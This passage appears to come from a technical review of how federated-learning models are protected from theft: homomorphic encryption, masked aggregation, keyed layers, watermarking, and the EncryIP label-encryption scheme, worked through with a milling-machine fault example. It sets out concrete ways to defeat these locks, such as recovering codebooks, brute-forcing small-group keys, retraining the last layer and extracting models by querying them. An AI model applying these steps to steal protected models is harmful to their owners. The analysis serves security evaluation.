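5. The server applies the encrypted last layer and finds the class with the highest score, still without decrypting anything.
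6. A quorum of clients, meaning enough of them to decrypt, converts the answer into a ciphertext that only the asking client can read.

Suppose the factories have 420, 210 and 70 recordings of bearing damage, and their training changes one weight for that class by 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4. The shared change is (420 × 0.2 + 210 × 0.5 − 70 × 0.4)/700 = 0.23. A factory with no recordings of bearing damage would have no influence on this weight. The server never learns the counts, so the label-counting attacks on ordinary updates don't work here.

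Kanpak and colleagues tested HE-OFT on four text datasets and one image dataset. It kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a version that decrypts the model and shares it with everyone. This comparison measures only the accuracy lost by keeping the model secret. On a six-class question dataset, a client training alone reached 40% accuracy, HE-OFT 61%, the disclosed version 71%, and a model trained on pooled data 97%. Most of the gap to pooled training on this task comes from dividing very uneven data among ten clients that exchange their results only once. On another text dataset, accuracy rose from 79% to 97% when the classes were spread more evenly.

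These tests used public networks for text and photographs, but the factories would need one for the vibration of milling machines, and an equally good one may not exist.

### Why HE-OFT has to ration its answers

HE-OFT returns only the predicted class, because a client could use the scores to work out the model's last layer. That layer is linear and the client already knows the features it sent, so with 768 features, 769 sets of scores are enough to solve for the whole layer. With only the predicted classes, a client needs 16 to 260 times as many queries, depending on the number of classes, to build a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time.

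Kanpak and colleagues found that the number of queries needed is roughly

Q = 0.4 × C × d / ε,

where C is the number of classes, d the number of features and ε the share of answers on which the copy may differ. (This ε has nothing to do with differential privacy.) For five machine states, 768 features and 90% agreement, Q is 15,360. Two colluding factories could split the work, so each should get fewer than 7,680 answers. A factory that checked one machine every ten minutes would use up that allowance in 53 days.

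The formula assumes that the attacker chooses queries to learn as much as possible. Ordinary recordings from one machine resemble each other and would reveal less, so the factories might safely allow more queries. But Kanpak and colleagues used a simple attack, and they point out that a skilled cryptanalyst could need fewer queries. They also tried deliberately returning some wrong answers, but this harmed honest users at least as much as it slowed the copying.

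Queries are slow, taking 443 seconds with four classes and 1,713 seconds with a hundred on one processor core. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor would reduce these times to 56 and 255 seconds. Finding the highest score under encryption takes up almost all of the time, and a version that returned the scores instead would need only 2.6 seconds. Each query also causes 13.5 MiB of traffic among ten clients. A seven-minute wait is fine for planning next week's maintenance but too long for stopping a machine before a worn tool breaks.

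There are three weaknesses in the security as well:

- The server must follow the protocol. A dishonest one could present part of the encrypted model as if it were the answer to a query, and the clients would help to decrypt it because all ciphertexts look alike to them. With four classes, the whole last layer fits into a single ciphertext. The clients could have someone recompute every answer, but HE-OFT doesn't include this check.
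- The noise that clients add during decryption, like the small errors in 301, 499 and 401 above, was too small in the tested version for the security proof to apply. If a client repeated the same query about 500,000 times, the noise would average out, and with the server's help the client could recover the secret key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend refusing repeated queries and adding much more noise, which doesn't slow the system down.
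- All clients had to take part in every answer. If one factory's computer were down, none of the others could get a diagnosis. Requiring only two of the three would fix this, but any two could then decrypt the model.

### Keeping the model from the server

Sometimes the clients trust each other with the model but don't want the server's operator to have it. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) handles this case without homomorphic encryption. Each client adds random masks to its weights, and the server sums the masked weights. In ordinary secure aggregation, the server then gets the information needed to remove the masks from the total. In EIFL, the clients exchange that information encrypted with keys the server doesn't have, and remove the masks themselves.

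The clients also check the server's arithmetic. Suppose a model has two weights and three clients hold the values (1, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct total is (5, 3). A dishonest server changes this to (5, 4). The clients feed the masked total they received into a hash function and use the output to generate a random vector, say (4, 1). Each client multiplies its own weights by the vector and adds up the products, which gives 6, 12 and 5, or 23 together. The false total gives 4 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 24, so the clients detect the error. This check should also expose a server that sends each client a differently altered model to defeat secure aggregation.

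Liao and colleagues overstate how hard it would be for a server to cheat when they argue that it would have to search through all possible models. In the example, the false total would pass if the second number in the random vector happened to be 0. The server can work out the vector for any false total in advance and keep trying until one passes. If each number in the vector had only 16 bits, this would take about 65,000 attempts, so the numbers need to be much longer.

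EIFL takes little computing time. With 20 clients and 100,000 weights, hiding the total from the server took 0.8 milliseconds per client in each round, compared with 27 seconds for an earlier method, VCD-FL. The whole protocol took about two seconds. Accuracy on three image collections was 0.2 to 1.7 points lower than with federated averaging, and training needed 7% to 11% more rounds, mainly because EIFL rounds the weights to 16 bits. But every client gets the finished model in readable form, and any of them could send it to the server.

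### Encrypting only some of the weights

Selective encryption is a compromise for federations that find full homomorphic encryption too resource-intensive. Hu and Li found in *MASKCRYPT* that encryption inflates the weights about 20 times with CKKS and 200 times with Paillier. If the clients encrypt one fifth of the weights with CKKS, they send 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 times the original volume instead of 20 times. This is a 4.17-fold reduction, close to the measured reduction of up to 4.15-fold.

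All clients have to encrypt the same positions so that the server can add the encrypted parts together. To choose these positions, each client ranks the weights it most wants to hide, favouring those whose absence would most increase the error of the part left visible. The server then takes the top choices from each list in turn. With this method, an attack that guesses whether a particular example was in the training data was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

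Hu and Li designed the method to protect training data, and it protects the model less well. The server still sees four fifths of the weights, and with some labelled recordings it could train replacements for the rest. The factories could encrypt the whole last layer, which is small and leaks the label counts. That would hide the counts from the direct attack, but the server would still see all the layers that extract features.

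### A key inside the network

A keyed network is meant to give useless answers to anyone who has the weights but not the key. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics*, call their version Implicit Neural Federated Learning. They replace some of the network's ordinary layers, which compute Wx + b from an input x, with layers that compute

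y = α(Wx + b) + (1 − α)Δ.

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and Δ is a list of corrections from a small additional network. For each output i, that network receives only the position 2π(i)/(N − 1) − 1, with no information about the input. N is the number of outputs, and π is a secret reordering of the numbers from 0 to N − 1. With five outputs, the positions are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in an order that only key holders know.

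Suppose the small network turns these positions into the corrections 2, −4, 0, 6 and −2, and the key puts them in the order (6, 2, −2, −4, 0). For one recording, Wx + b is (−4, 6, 2, 8, 0). If α is 0.5, a factory with the key gets the scores (1, 4, 0, 2, 0) and reads "tool wear". A thief who leaves the corrections in their original order gets (−1, 1, 1, 7, −1) and reads "bearing damage".

Zhang and colleagues tested this method, which adds little computation, on classifying cancers from protein measurements. It was slightly more accurate than ordinary federated averaging. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the small network, and random positions produced no usable output.

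However, the lock is weaker than it looks because the corrections are the same for every input. In the example, the thief's scores are always off by (2, 3, −1, −5, 1). Anyone with a few labelled recordings could learn these five numbers by ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues analyse a thief who guesses the default order or leaves out the small network, but not one who retrains.

They also argue that the key disrupts attacks on the gradients, since a server without it computes the wrong values. This may make a client's data harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't hide the labels. If the last layer has a key, the gradient of its bias b is α(pᵢ − yᵢ), which is still negative only for the true class. A server that receives the updated bias can read this sign without the key. With label encryption, the server would at least see a codeword instead of a class.

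### Marking each client's copy

HE-OFT stops clients from copying the model by withholding it, but clients then wait minutes for each answer. For most federations, it may be more realistic to accept that clients can copy the model and to make sure a leak has consequences. This approach suits industrial partners well because they know who the other partners are and have contracts.

Ordinary federated averaging sends everyone the same model, so a leaked copy could have come from anyone. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) therefore made it a requirement that the server send out slightly different versions. TraMark, the method in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, does this by dividing the weights into two regions:

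1. The server averages the clients' weights in the main region as usual.
2. It leaves the watermark region out of the average, so each client's copy keeps its own values there.
3. It trains each copy's watermark region on a set of special inputs that is different for every client.
4. It sends each client its own copy for further training or for use.

The first factory's copy might learn to label certain recordings of music "overheating", and the second factory's copy to label certain recordings of speech "imbalance". If a suspicious diagnostic service appeared, the owners could submit both sets of recordings and see which one got the expected labels, without needing access to the service's weights.

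In tests across several federated settings, all marked models remained traceable and kept their accuracy on the main task. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* also found that the weights in the two regions depend strongly on each other, so a thief who tampers with the mark is likely to damage the classifier.

A leaker can evade EncryIP's tracing by passing on a table of codewords instead of a key. TraMark could still identify that leaker, because its evidence is in the weights and is copied with them.

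Two factories could still collude to weaken the watermarks. If they compared their copies on arrival, they would find that only the watermark region differs, and they could then average the two versions of that region, as in the BlackCATT experiments.

TraMark's server has to see each client's weights to build the marked copies, which rules out secure aggregation and leaves the factories' label counts exposed. The server also has every marked copy, so a factory accused of a leak could claim that the server was the source.

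*FedCIP* (2023) has the clients mark the model. Each client in a training cycle contributes a short string of bits, and the signs of certain weights encode the combined string. Eight clients contributing ten bits each would produce an 80-bit string. To trace a leak, the owners read the string from the stolen weights and find the cycle it matches, which narrows the suspects to the clients who took part in that cycle. This could work in a large federation that selects different clients each time. The three factories take part in every round, so the mark would not show which one leaked the model.

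### Proving ownership as a group

Sometimes the owners only need to prove that a model is theirs. Most watermarks require someone to keep the secret that reveals the mark, and that person could also use it to remove the mark. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* divides the secret among the clients, much as threshold encryption divides a key. During training, each client embeds only its own piece, and secure aggregation hides the individual contributions from the server. A large enough group of clients can later verify the mark together, but no single client can.

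In tests, the mark remained detectable with many clients, reduced accuracy only slightly and survived several common attempts to remove it. It has a clear advantage over TraMark for the factories, because they could prove ownership without showing the server their separate updates. But they couldn't use it to identify which factory leaked the model, since they all have the same model.

*FLClear* (2025) produces evidence that a court might find easier to understand. The verifier rearranges the suspect model's weights into a second network that generates a picture, then compares that picture with the owner's registered image by eye or with a similarity score. The verifier needs access to the weights, so the method wouldn't help against a service that only answers queries.

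### How the methods compare with label encryption

The comparison below assumes that every client has the codebook and the server doesn't. The middle column lists adversaries that label encryption fails to stop or expose, and the right-hand column lists cases where it does better.

| Method | Additional protection | Where label encryption does better |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption, model released at the end | The server can't read the model or count labels during training, even with one client's help | An outsider who steals the released model gets readable diagnoses |
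| HE-OFT | A client has no complete model to resell, and an outsider has none to steal | A dishonest server that tricks the clients into decrypting the last layer gets readable classes |
| EIFL | The server can't read the combined model or tamper with it unnoticed | An outsider who copies the model from a client gets readable diagnoses |
| Selective encryption | The server sees only part of each update | An outsider who copies the finished model gets readable diagnoses |
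| Implicit Neural Federated Learning | An outsider with the weights has to repair the network, and can't just look up what its outputs mean | The server can read true classes from the last layer's gradients, not just codewords |
| TraMark | The owners can identify a client that leaks its copy | Anyone with a leaked copy can use it immediately |
| Threshold watermarking | The clients can jointly prove that a stolen model is theirs | Anyone with a stolen copy can use it immediately |

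## Can a stolen model be used without the key?

Label encryption should help most against an outsider who has the weights but not the key. They might copy the model and its software from a computer on the shop floor. Zhao and colleagues also describe attacks that recover models from a device's electromagnetic emissions or the timing of its memory.

Mu and colleagues tested EncryIP against an intruder who decrypts with a wrong key, but not against one who tries to use the model without a key. The attacks below on EncryIP's codebook, keys and last layer are therefore deductions from its published algorithms, not measured results. Researchers have carried out similar attacks on other locked networks.

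In the wrong-key test, accuracy on images of ten kinds of objects fell from 90.9% to 0.75%, oddly far below the 10% expected from random guessing. The wrong key may have mostly produced numbers that stand for no class. Or the test may have decrypted the same fixed codeword for every image of a class, so the wrong key consistently swapped the class names. In the second case, the answers still contained nearly all the information, and a thief would only have to work out which name stood for which class.

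### Reading the codebook off the model

A thief can break a fixed codebook by counting codewords, but one who has a labelled recording of each machine state can read the codewords directly from the network's raw scores. If the network diagnoses all five recordings correctly, the thief has the whole codebook.

A competitor with the same type of milling machine can make these recordings itself. It can record normal running at any time, and it can record faults by fitting a worn tool or clamping an off-centre weight to the spindle. Bearing damage is harder to stage, but the competitor can skip one state, because the last unmatched codeword must belong to it.

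Labelled recordings picked at random take longer to cover every class. With K equally common classes, the average number needed is

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

which is about 29 for ten classes, or 19 if the thief infers the last class by elimination. Machine states are not equally common. With shares of 60, 20, 10, 7 and 3%, it takes 39 recordings on average to see all five states, mainly because overheating is so rare, but only 14 to see four of them. The three factories used 10,000 recordings to train the model.

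A network that makes mistakes will sometimes give the thief a wrong codebook entry. If it is right 90% of the time for every state, the thief gets a fully correct codebook in 59% of attempts with one recording per state, and in 87% with three recordings per state and a majority vote. The thief may also notice a mistake when two states seem to share a codeword.

The attack needs more examples as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would need about 7,500 random examples. Label encryption might therefore slow down someone who steals a model for recognising thousands of spare parts, but fault classifiers usually have few classes.

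### Turning the codewords back into ordinary outputs

Once the thief has the codebook, it can remove the codewords from the network for good. The codeword for imbalance has its three 1s in places 5, 8 and 11, so the thief can define an ordinary score for imbalance as

z_imbalance = z₅ + z₈ + z₁₁.

Each of these scores is a weighted sum of the same features plus a constant, so adding the three sets of weights gives a single set that computes the new score directly. If the thief does this for every state, the last layer has five outputs instead of fifteen, and the network becomes an ordinary classifier again without any training.

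The converted network may even be more useful than the licensed one in doubtful cases. Suppose a recording produces these fifteen scores:

| Part of the ciphertext | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| u₃ | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

EncryIP's software takes the three largest scores and gets the malformed ciphertext (3, 4, 1), which the two workshops read differently. The thief adds up the scores for each codeword and gets 13 for imbalance, 11 for overheating, 8 for tool wear, 5 for bearing damage and 3 for normal running. The thief diagnoses imbalance, with a warning that overheating is a close second.

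### A group too small to hide a key

A thief can also look for a working key. EncryIP's security theorem relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is plausible only in very large groups. But Mu and colleagues chose q based on the number of classes "for simplicity", so q is only 11 for ten classes and 1,009 for a thousand.

The software on the shop floor has to contain the public key to randomise the outputs. In the five-state example, the thief can use this key to find the working key (3, 0), just as a server could in a federation.

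Randomising the outputs doesn't stop this key from decrypting them. For the randomised ciphertext (5, 3, 5), the mask is 5³ = 125, which is 4 modulo 11. Dividing 5 by 4 modulo 11 gives 4, the message for imbalance. The thief still needs the list that pairs messages with machine states, but EncryIP doesn't treat that list as secret.

For any q, the thief can make a working key, (x, 0), by finding a number x such that g₁^x = h. This takes at most q attempts, which is practical when q is 11 or 1,009.

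The theorem correctly states that the scheme is secure if the assumption holds, but the assumption fails in a group this small. The proof also omits, as negligible, a case that occurs with probability 1/q. That probability is negligible for a 49-digit q, but it is about 9% for q = 11.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger q would be more secure and less efficient, and they found that accuracy stayed stable across the values they tried. But with three outputs per group member, a q of one million would require three million outputs, and an ordinary computer could still search a million powers in about a second.

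### Training a new last layer

Suppose the owner managed to hide the codewords completely. The thief could still keep the layers that extract features, discard the last layer and train a new one:

1. It runs a few labelled recordings through the remaining layers and saves the features.
2. It adds a last layer with five ordinary outputs.
3. It trains only this layer on the saved features and the plain labels.

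If the network extracts 64 features, the new layer has 64 × 5 weights and 5 constants, or 325 numbers. A small amount of data can be enough, as in model completion, because the features already place recordings of the same state close together.

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, measured how well this works on a different kind of lock. SpanKey adds or multiplies secret numbers into the network's inner layers and trains the network to reject inputs that arrive with the wrong numbers. When a thief ran the stolen network on handwritten digits without any key, it rejected 99.2% of them. Yan then replaced the last layer, trained the new one on a few labelled digits, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same digits:

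| Labelled digits | New last layer on the stolen network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Fifty handwritten digits, about five of each, were enough to undo SpanKey's lock. SpanKey's last layer was trained on plain labels, so Yan could start the new layer from the old weights for the ten digits. EncryIP would probably take somewhat more examples, because a thief who couldn't read the codewords would have to start from random weights. Machine faults may also be harder to tell apart than digits, which would raise the number further.

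A stolen model's accuracy depends on which layers the thief keeps. When Yan kept only the first layer and trained the rest on 50 digits, accuracy was 58.8%, which is worse than training from scratch. Yan thinks the secret numbers had contaminated that layer. But the first layer of any network extracts only simple features, and Yan did not run the same test on an unlocked network, so the cause is unclear.

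According to *IDEA*, many locks are easy to remove because they mainly change the last one or two layers, while the earlier layers respond almost the same way with or without the key. IDEA therefore trains four hidden layers, spread through the network, to respond differently to unauthorised inputs. EncryIP changes only the training targets, and nothing in its training makes the features less useful to somebody without a key.

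### What EncryIP's fine-tuning test measured

Mu and colleagues tested fine-tuning by splitting each data set into five parts and training the model on one part after another, starting each time from the previous result. Accuracy changed as expected, and the method for tracing leaks stayed close to 100% reliable.

However, the fine-tuning experiment used encrypted labels. To repeat it, a thief would need the right codeword for every training example, and a thief who has the codewords can already decode the model's outputs. The experiment is closer to an owner updating a product with new data. It supports the claim that the encryption still works after such updates, but it can't show how well the encryption protects against a thief who trains on plain labels.

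A better test would give an attacker the weights and a small number of plainly labelled examples, then compare the result with training from scratch, as Yan did. It should also check the tracing method. After the attacker replaces the last layer, the network can't output a malformed ciphertext. It will assign the arbitrator's music to one of the five states, and that output won't identify a leaker because no key is involved.

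### Attacks on other locked networks

Plain fine-tuning doesn't defeat every lock. Several locks have withstood it, only to fail when somebody designed an attack for that particular lock.

One such lock is the passport, a secret input that the network uses to calculate how strongly to scale the features in certain layers. *LymphNode* (2026), which proposes its own lock, fine-tuned both kinds of network on 10% of a standard image collection. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy was 54.9% with the passport lock and 52.5% with LymphNode, compared with about 95% originally. The test used a single learning rate, 0.01, so an attacker who tried others might have done better.

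The attack in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) had already done much better against passports with the same share of data. Ordinary training rarely flips the sign of a scaling factor, so factors that start with the wrong sign tend to keep it. The attack inserts a small extra network that makes sign changes easier. On a network with 18 passport layers, it restored accuracy to 92.1%, compared with 94.8% for the real passport.

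The thief doesn't need the owner's training data for this attack. With 10,000 similar images that the owner had never used, Chen and colleagues reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with the original model's 93.1%. The attack recovered less of the original accuracy on a harder dataset with 256 classes, reaching 47.9% compared with 55.4%, but this was still nearly double the 24.9% that plain fine-tuning achieved.

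Owners train "non-transferable" models to work on only one kind of data. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) recounts how basic fine-tuning on up to 30% of the authorised data failed to unlock them. A later attack, TransNTL, succeeded with less than 10% by training on slightly distorted versions of the data. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a network that works only when its input images contain a secret pattern. A standard tool for finding such patterns restored just 31.1% accuracy, but an attack adapted to the lock was "highly effective" against the basic version of the lock.

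The standard for a successful defence is also debatable. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) locks a trained network by changing 23 to 48 of its weights, which cuts accuracy from 91–95% to 7–11%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the test images raised accuracy to 44–62%, and it was still rising when the fine-tuning stopped. An attacker who retraced the steps of the locking method reached 56–64%. Xue and colleagues call the method robust against both attacks, but the second recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on all three data sets.

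In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) broke a lock whose key is much longer than EncryIP's. The lock swaps neighbouring columns of weights according to a 256-bit key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip. With a separate key for each of three layers, guessing would take up to 2⁷⁶⁸ attempts. Basak and colleagues instead tested one bit at a time, trying both settings and keeping the one that gave higher accuracy on 5,000 labelled digits. In about seven minutes they recovered 85% of the key and raised the network's accuracy from 58% to 93.5%, close to the original 96.5%.

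They made this easier by using the same key in all three layers. The practical gain is also smaller than it looks. Their comparison network, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 digits, reached only 59% accuracy, but Yan's reached 96.9% with the same number, so a thief with that much labelled data would have little reason to steal the network. The experiment is still good evidence that a long key doesn't guarantee security. The attack works because a partly correct key makes the network partly accurate, so the attacker can use the accuracy to check each guess.

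Each correct codebook entry makes one more machine state readable, even if the rest of the table is missing. EncryIP's keys wouldn't have this weakness in a large group, because a key that is almost right decrypts no better than a random one.

### The InstaHide precedent

InstaHide, an earlier attempt to train networks on encoded data, hides images instead of labels. Its strongest version blends two private images with four public ones in random proportions, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels. It also blends the labels of the two private images in the same proportions. *InstaHide* (2020) reports that its developers tried and failed to break the method, and that they published a set of encoded images as a challenge to others.

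Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in under an hour. It contained 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, and they recovered all 100 almost perfectly. The attack had three steps:

1. They ignored the signs of the pixels, which cancelled the random flips.
2. They trained a network to recognise when two encoded images shared a private image, and used it to sort the 5,000 into groups.
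3. They searched for the private images that best explained each group.

The labels helped with the last step because the attacker could read the mixing proportions directly from them. For example, an encoded image labelled "0.3 cat, 0.2 dog" contains 30% of a private cat picture and 20% of a private dog picture.

Carlini and colleagues found that blending in more images made their attack on InstaHide work better, because the unrelated images averaged out into a uniform background. InstaHide's developers had argued that more images would make it safer. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that randomly altering the private images before encoding them stopped Carlini's attack, but they devised a second attack that worked despite the alterations.

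These attacks recover images, so they don't carry over directly to encrypted labels, but the underlying problem is similar. A network can learn from encoded data only if the encoding preserves some regular pattern, and an attacker can use the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that if an encoding allows useful training on nontrivial tasks, an attacker can do slightly better than chance at telling which of two data sets was encoded. The attacker's guaranteed advantage shrinks as the data set grows, so the theorem alone doesn't show that every encoding is easy to break.

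They also ask designers to make precise claims that others can disprove. For label encryption, one such claim might be that a thief with the weights and ten labelled recordings per state can't get above a stated accuracy.

### Possible ways to strengthen the lock

An owner could use a much larger group if the network wrote each part of the ciphertext in binary instead of having one output for each group member. With an elliptic-curve group like those common in internet security, this would take around 770 outputs, and a thief could no longer compute a decryption key from the public key. But the five states would still have five fixed codewords, which the thief could identify from one labelled recording of each state or bypass by replacing the network's last layer.

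The owner could instead use a large group, keep the weights on its own server and send out only randomised codewords. But then the server, not the label encryption, would protect the weights, and an ordinary login and an encrypted connection would protect the answers from outsiders just as well.

With EncryIP's small groups, even this arrangement could fail, because an outsider could try every possible key. For ten classes there are only 121 pairs of numbers to try. The outsider would submit the same recording several times and decrypt the answers with each pair. A working key returns the same class each time, while a wrong one returns different classes as the randomness changes.

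Label encryption works best against a thief who has no labelled data and can't easily get any. At first, this thief can use the stolen model only to sort recordings into five unnamed groups. That is a real obstacle, but it shrinks as the thief uses the model. If a certain codeword appears for a week before a bearing fails, the thief has learned what it means. Label encryption would delay such a thief, perhaps by months if some faults are rare.

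### Copying a model through its decrypted answers

None of these measures stops ordinary model extraction by a customer who has a valid key. Workshop A can run thousands of unlabelled recordings through the model, decrypt the answers, and use them as labels to train its own network, which gives plain diagnoses and needs no key. Unless workshop A happened to include the arbitrator's music among its recordings, the copy is unlikely to have learned the hidden response, so the tracing test would probably fail as well.

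Decrypted answers contain only the name of a state, not the probabilities, so workshop A needs more of them than it would with an unprotected model. That hardly matters when the model runs on workshop A's own computer. Zhao and colleagues describe how providers of online models can watch for suspicious queries, restrict access or slightly distort the answers, but a company that hands over the weights can do none of this.

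An owner that keeps the weights and decrypts the answers for its customers can use these defences. But attackers can choose each query based on earlier answers, so they need fewer queries. Zhao and colleagues also point out that stronger protection tends to make a model less useful to honest customers. Copying is hard to distinguish from normal use as well, because a workshop that checks its machines every few minutes has a good reason to send many queries.

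## What label encryption costs in accuracy and computing

Label encryption changes what the network has to learn, so honest users may get less accurate diagnoses, less informative answers or longer training. Mu and colleagues measured EncryIP's accuracy and training time, but only with all the data in one place.

### Three parts to get right

An ordinary network has one output per class, while EncryIP's has 3q, or 33 outputs for ten classes and 303 for a hundred. A diagnosis is correct only if all three parts of the codeword are correct. If the network got each part right 97% of the time and errors in the three parts were independent, the whole codeword would be right about 91% of the time (0.97³).

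In practice the errors should mostly coincide. The network computes all three parts from the same features, so a recording in which noise hides the imbalance will probably cause errors in all of them. The first two parts also carry the same information, because both depend only on the random number r. In the milling-machine codebook, for example, every state with a 3 in the first part has a 9 in the second.

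The results support this. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, was right 63.5% of the time on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, and 61.7% of the time with encrypted labels. If it had got each part of a codeword right 63.5% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got the whole codeword right only 26% of the time. Single parts may be somewhat easier to predict than whole classes, because classes can share them, but that could hardly explain the gap between 26% and 61.7%.

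Longer labels can even improve accuracy. In an example from *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri give ten digits 15-bit codewords that differ from each other in at least seven places. The classifier picks the codeword closest to the network's output, which corrects up to three wrong bits. This works only if errors in different positions are fairly uncorrelated, so they advise against positions that group the classes in similar ways. EncryIP doesn't follow that advice, but because it doesn't correct errors, it benefits from correlation, since three wrong parts in one recording do less harm than one wrong part in each of three recordings.

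EncryIP couldn't correct errors reliably with its present codebooks. Tool wear, (3, 9, 4), and overheating, (3, 9, 1), differ in a single part because they have the same r. With ten classes and eleven possible values of r, the chance that at least two classes share one is over 99%. An owner could instead choose the values so that any two states differ in all three parts:

| Machine state | r | Ciphertext |
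|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | (3, 9, 5) |
| Tool wear | 2 | (9, 4, 9) |
| Imbalance | 0 | (1, 1, 4) |
| Bearing damage | 4 | (4, 5, 1) |
| Overheating | 3 | (5, 3, 3) |

If the network now output (3, 4, 5), the software could correct it to (3, 9, 5). With r = 0, the third part of the codeword for "imbalance" is the unencrypted message, but a slightly larger group would avoid that. The software's list would also need to include the malformed codeword used for tracing, or the software might correct that too.

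Making codewords even longer, for instance to resist collusion, would probably not keep improving accuracy. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* that a large distance between codewords makes the avoidable errors vanish if the noise in each position is independent. If some of the noise comes from the class itself, a minimum error remains whatever the code. In their tests on image collections, the improvement levelled off at a moderate distance when there were more classes. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each position, whereas EncryIP's outputs share almost the whole network and so should have more noise in common.

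### EncryIP's accuracy

Mu and colleagues trained three types of network on four image collections, with ordinary and with encrypted labels. They repeated each experiment 30 times and kept the common settings the same. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Network | Data | Ordinary labels | Encrypted labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
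| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.36 ± 0.14 | 99.30 ± 0.06 | −0.06 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.30 ± 0.46 | 90.94 ± 0.51 | +0.64 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 73.22 ± 0.36 | 72.79 ± 0.30 | −0.43 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 62.31 ± 0.10 | 61.78 ± 0.06 | −0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | MNIST | 99.05 ± 0.11 | 98.79 ± 0.15 | −0.26 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | 86.75 ± 0.36 | 85.08 ± 1.01 | −1.67 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-100 | 63.47 ± 0.31 | 61.65 ± 0.53 | −1.82 |
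| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 65.02 ± 0.16 | 64.61 ± 0.13 | −0.41 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 99.14 ± 0.06 | 99.23 ± 0.10 | +0.09 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 85.63 ± 0.22 | 84.57 ± 0.31 | −1.06 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 54.39 ± 0.49 | 52.82 ± 0.40 | −1.57 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.73 ± 0.20 | 56.15 ± 0.20 | −0.58 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve combinations, and the average change over all twelve was a loss of 0.64 percentage points. Mu and colleagues report relative changes, so GoogLeNet's loss of 1.82 points on CIFAR-100 appears as 2.86%. They also leave out the signs, so ResNet18's gain on CIFAR-10 looks like a loss. Their figure of 0.84% for GoogLeNet on MNIST doesn't match the accuracies, which give 0.26%.

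A firm that trained ResNet18 once on CIFAR-10 couldn't tell whether encryption had helped, because the gain of 0.64 points is about as large as the usual difference between runs. Averages over 30 runs are more precise. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that gain is

√((0.46² + 0.51²)/30) ≈ 0.13 points,

so the gain is about five times its standard error. GoogLeNet's loss on CIFAR-100 is about sixteen times its standard error. Most of these differences are therefore real, and the claim in the paper's abstract that EncryIP works "without compromising its accuracy" is slightly too strong.

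The wider output layer doesn't seem to be the main cause of the accuracy loss. GoogLeNet and AlexNet lost less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in its standard version, than on CIFAR-100. ResNet18's gain may come from the training settings. A target with three 1s can produce gradients up to three times as large, so training takes bigger steps at the same learning rate. Mu and colleagues also varied the number of classes and the amount of training data and found little effect, but they show these results only for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the combination in which encryption helped most.

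These losses are small compared with those of LabObf, which reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 8.7 points while disguising labels from a partner. But a small average loss can include a large loss on a rare fault. If overheating makes up 3% of recordings, a network could miss an additional fifth of all overheating cases and lose only 0.6 points overall.

### What the wrong key gives away

With the wrong key, ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.75%, far below random guessing. Decryption to numbers that stand for no class can't be the main reason, because ten of the eleven numbers in the group stand for a class. More likely, the test decrypted the fixed codewords without randomising them.

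A wrong key multiplies the message by a factor that depends on r. Unless r is 0, this factor is never 1, so a wrong key always turns a correct codeword into a wrong class. It can give the right class only when the network makes a mistake and the two errors cancel, which should happen for about one in eleven of the network's mistakes. ResNet18 was wrong on 9.06% of the images, so a wrong key should give the right class on about 0.82% of them, close to the reported 0.75%. The same calculation gives 0.06% on MNIST and 0.27% on CIFAR-100, which match the reported figures. It fits GoogLeNet less well, particularly on MNIST, where it gives 0.11% and the reported figure is 2.16%. If the outputs were properly randomised, a wrong key should give the right class one time in eleven, or about 9%.

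Suppose the milling-machine network makes no mistakes, and a thief decrypts its fixed codewords with the wrong key (4, 0):

| True state | Decrypted answer |
|---|---|
| Normal running | Overheating |
| Tool wear | Normal running |
| Imbalance | Overheating |
| Bearing damage | Imbalance |
| Overheating | Tool wear |

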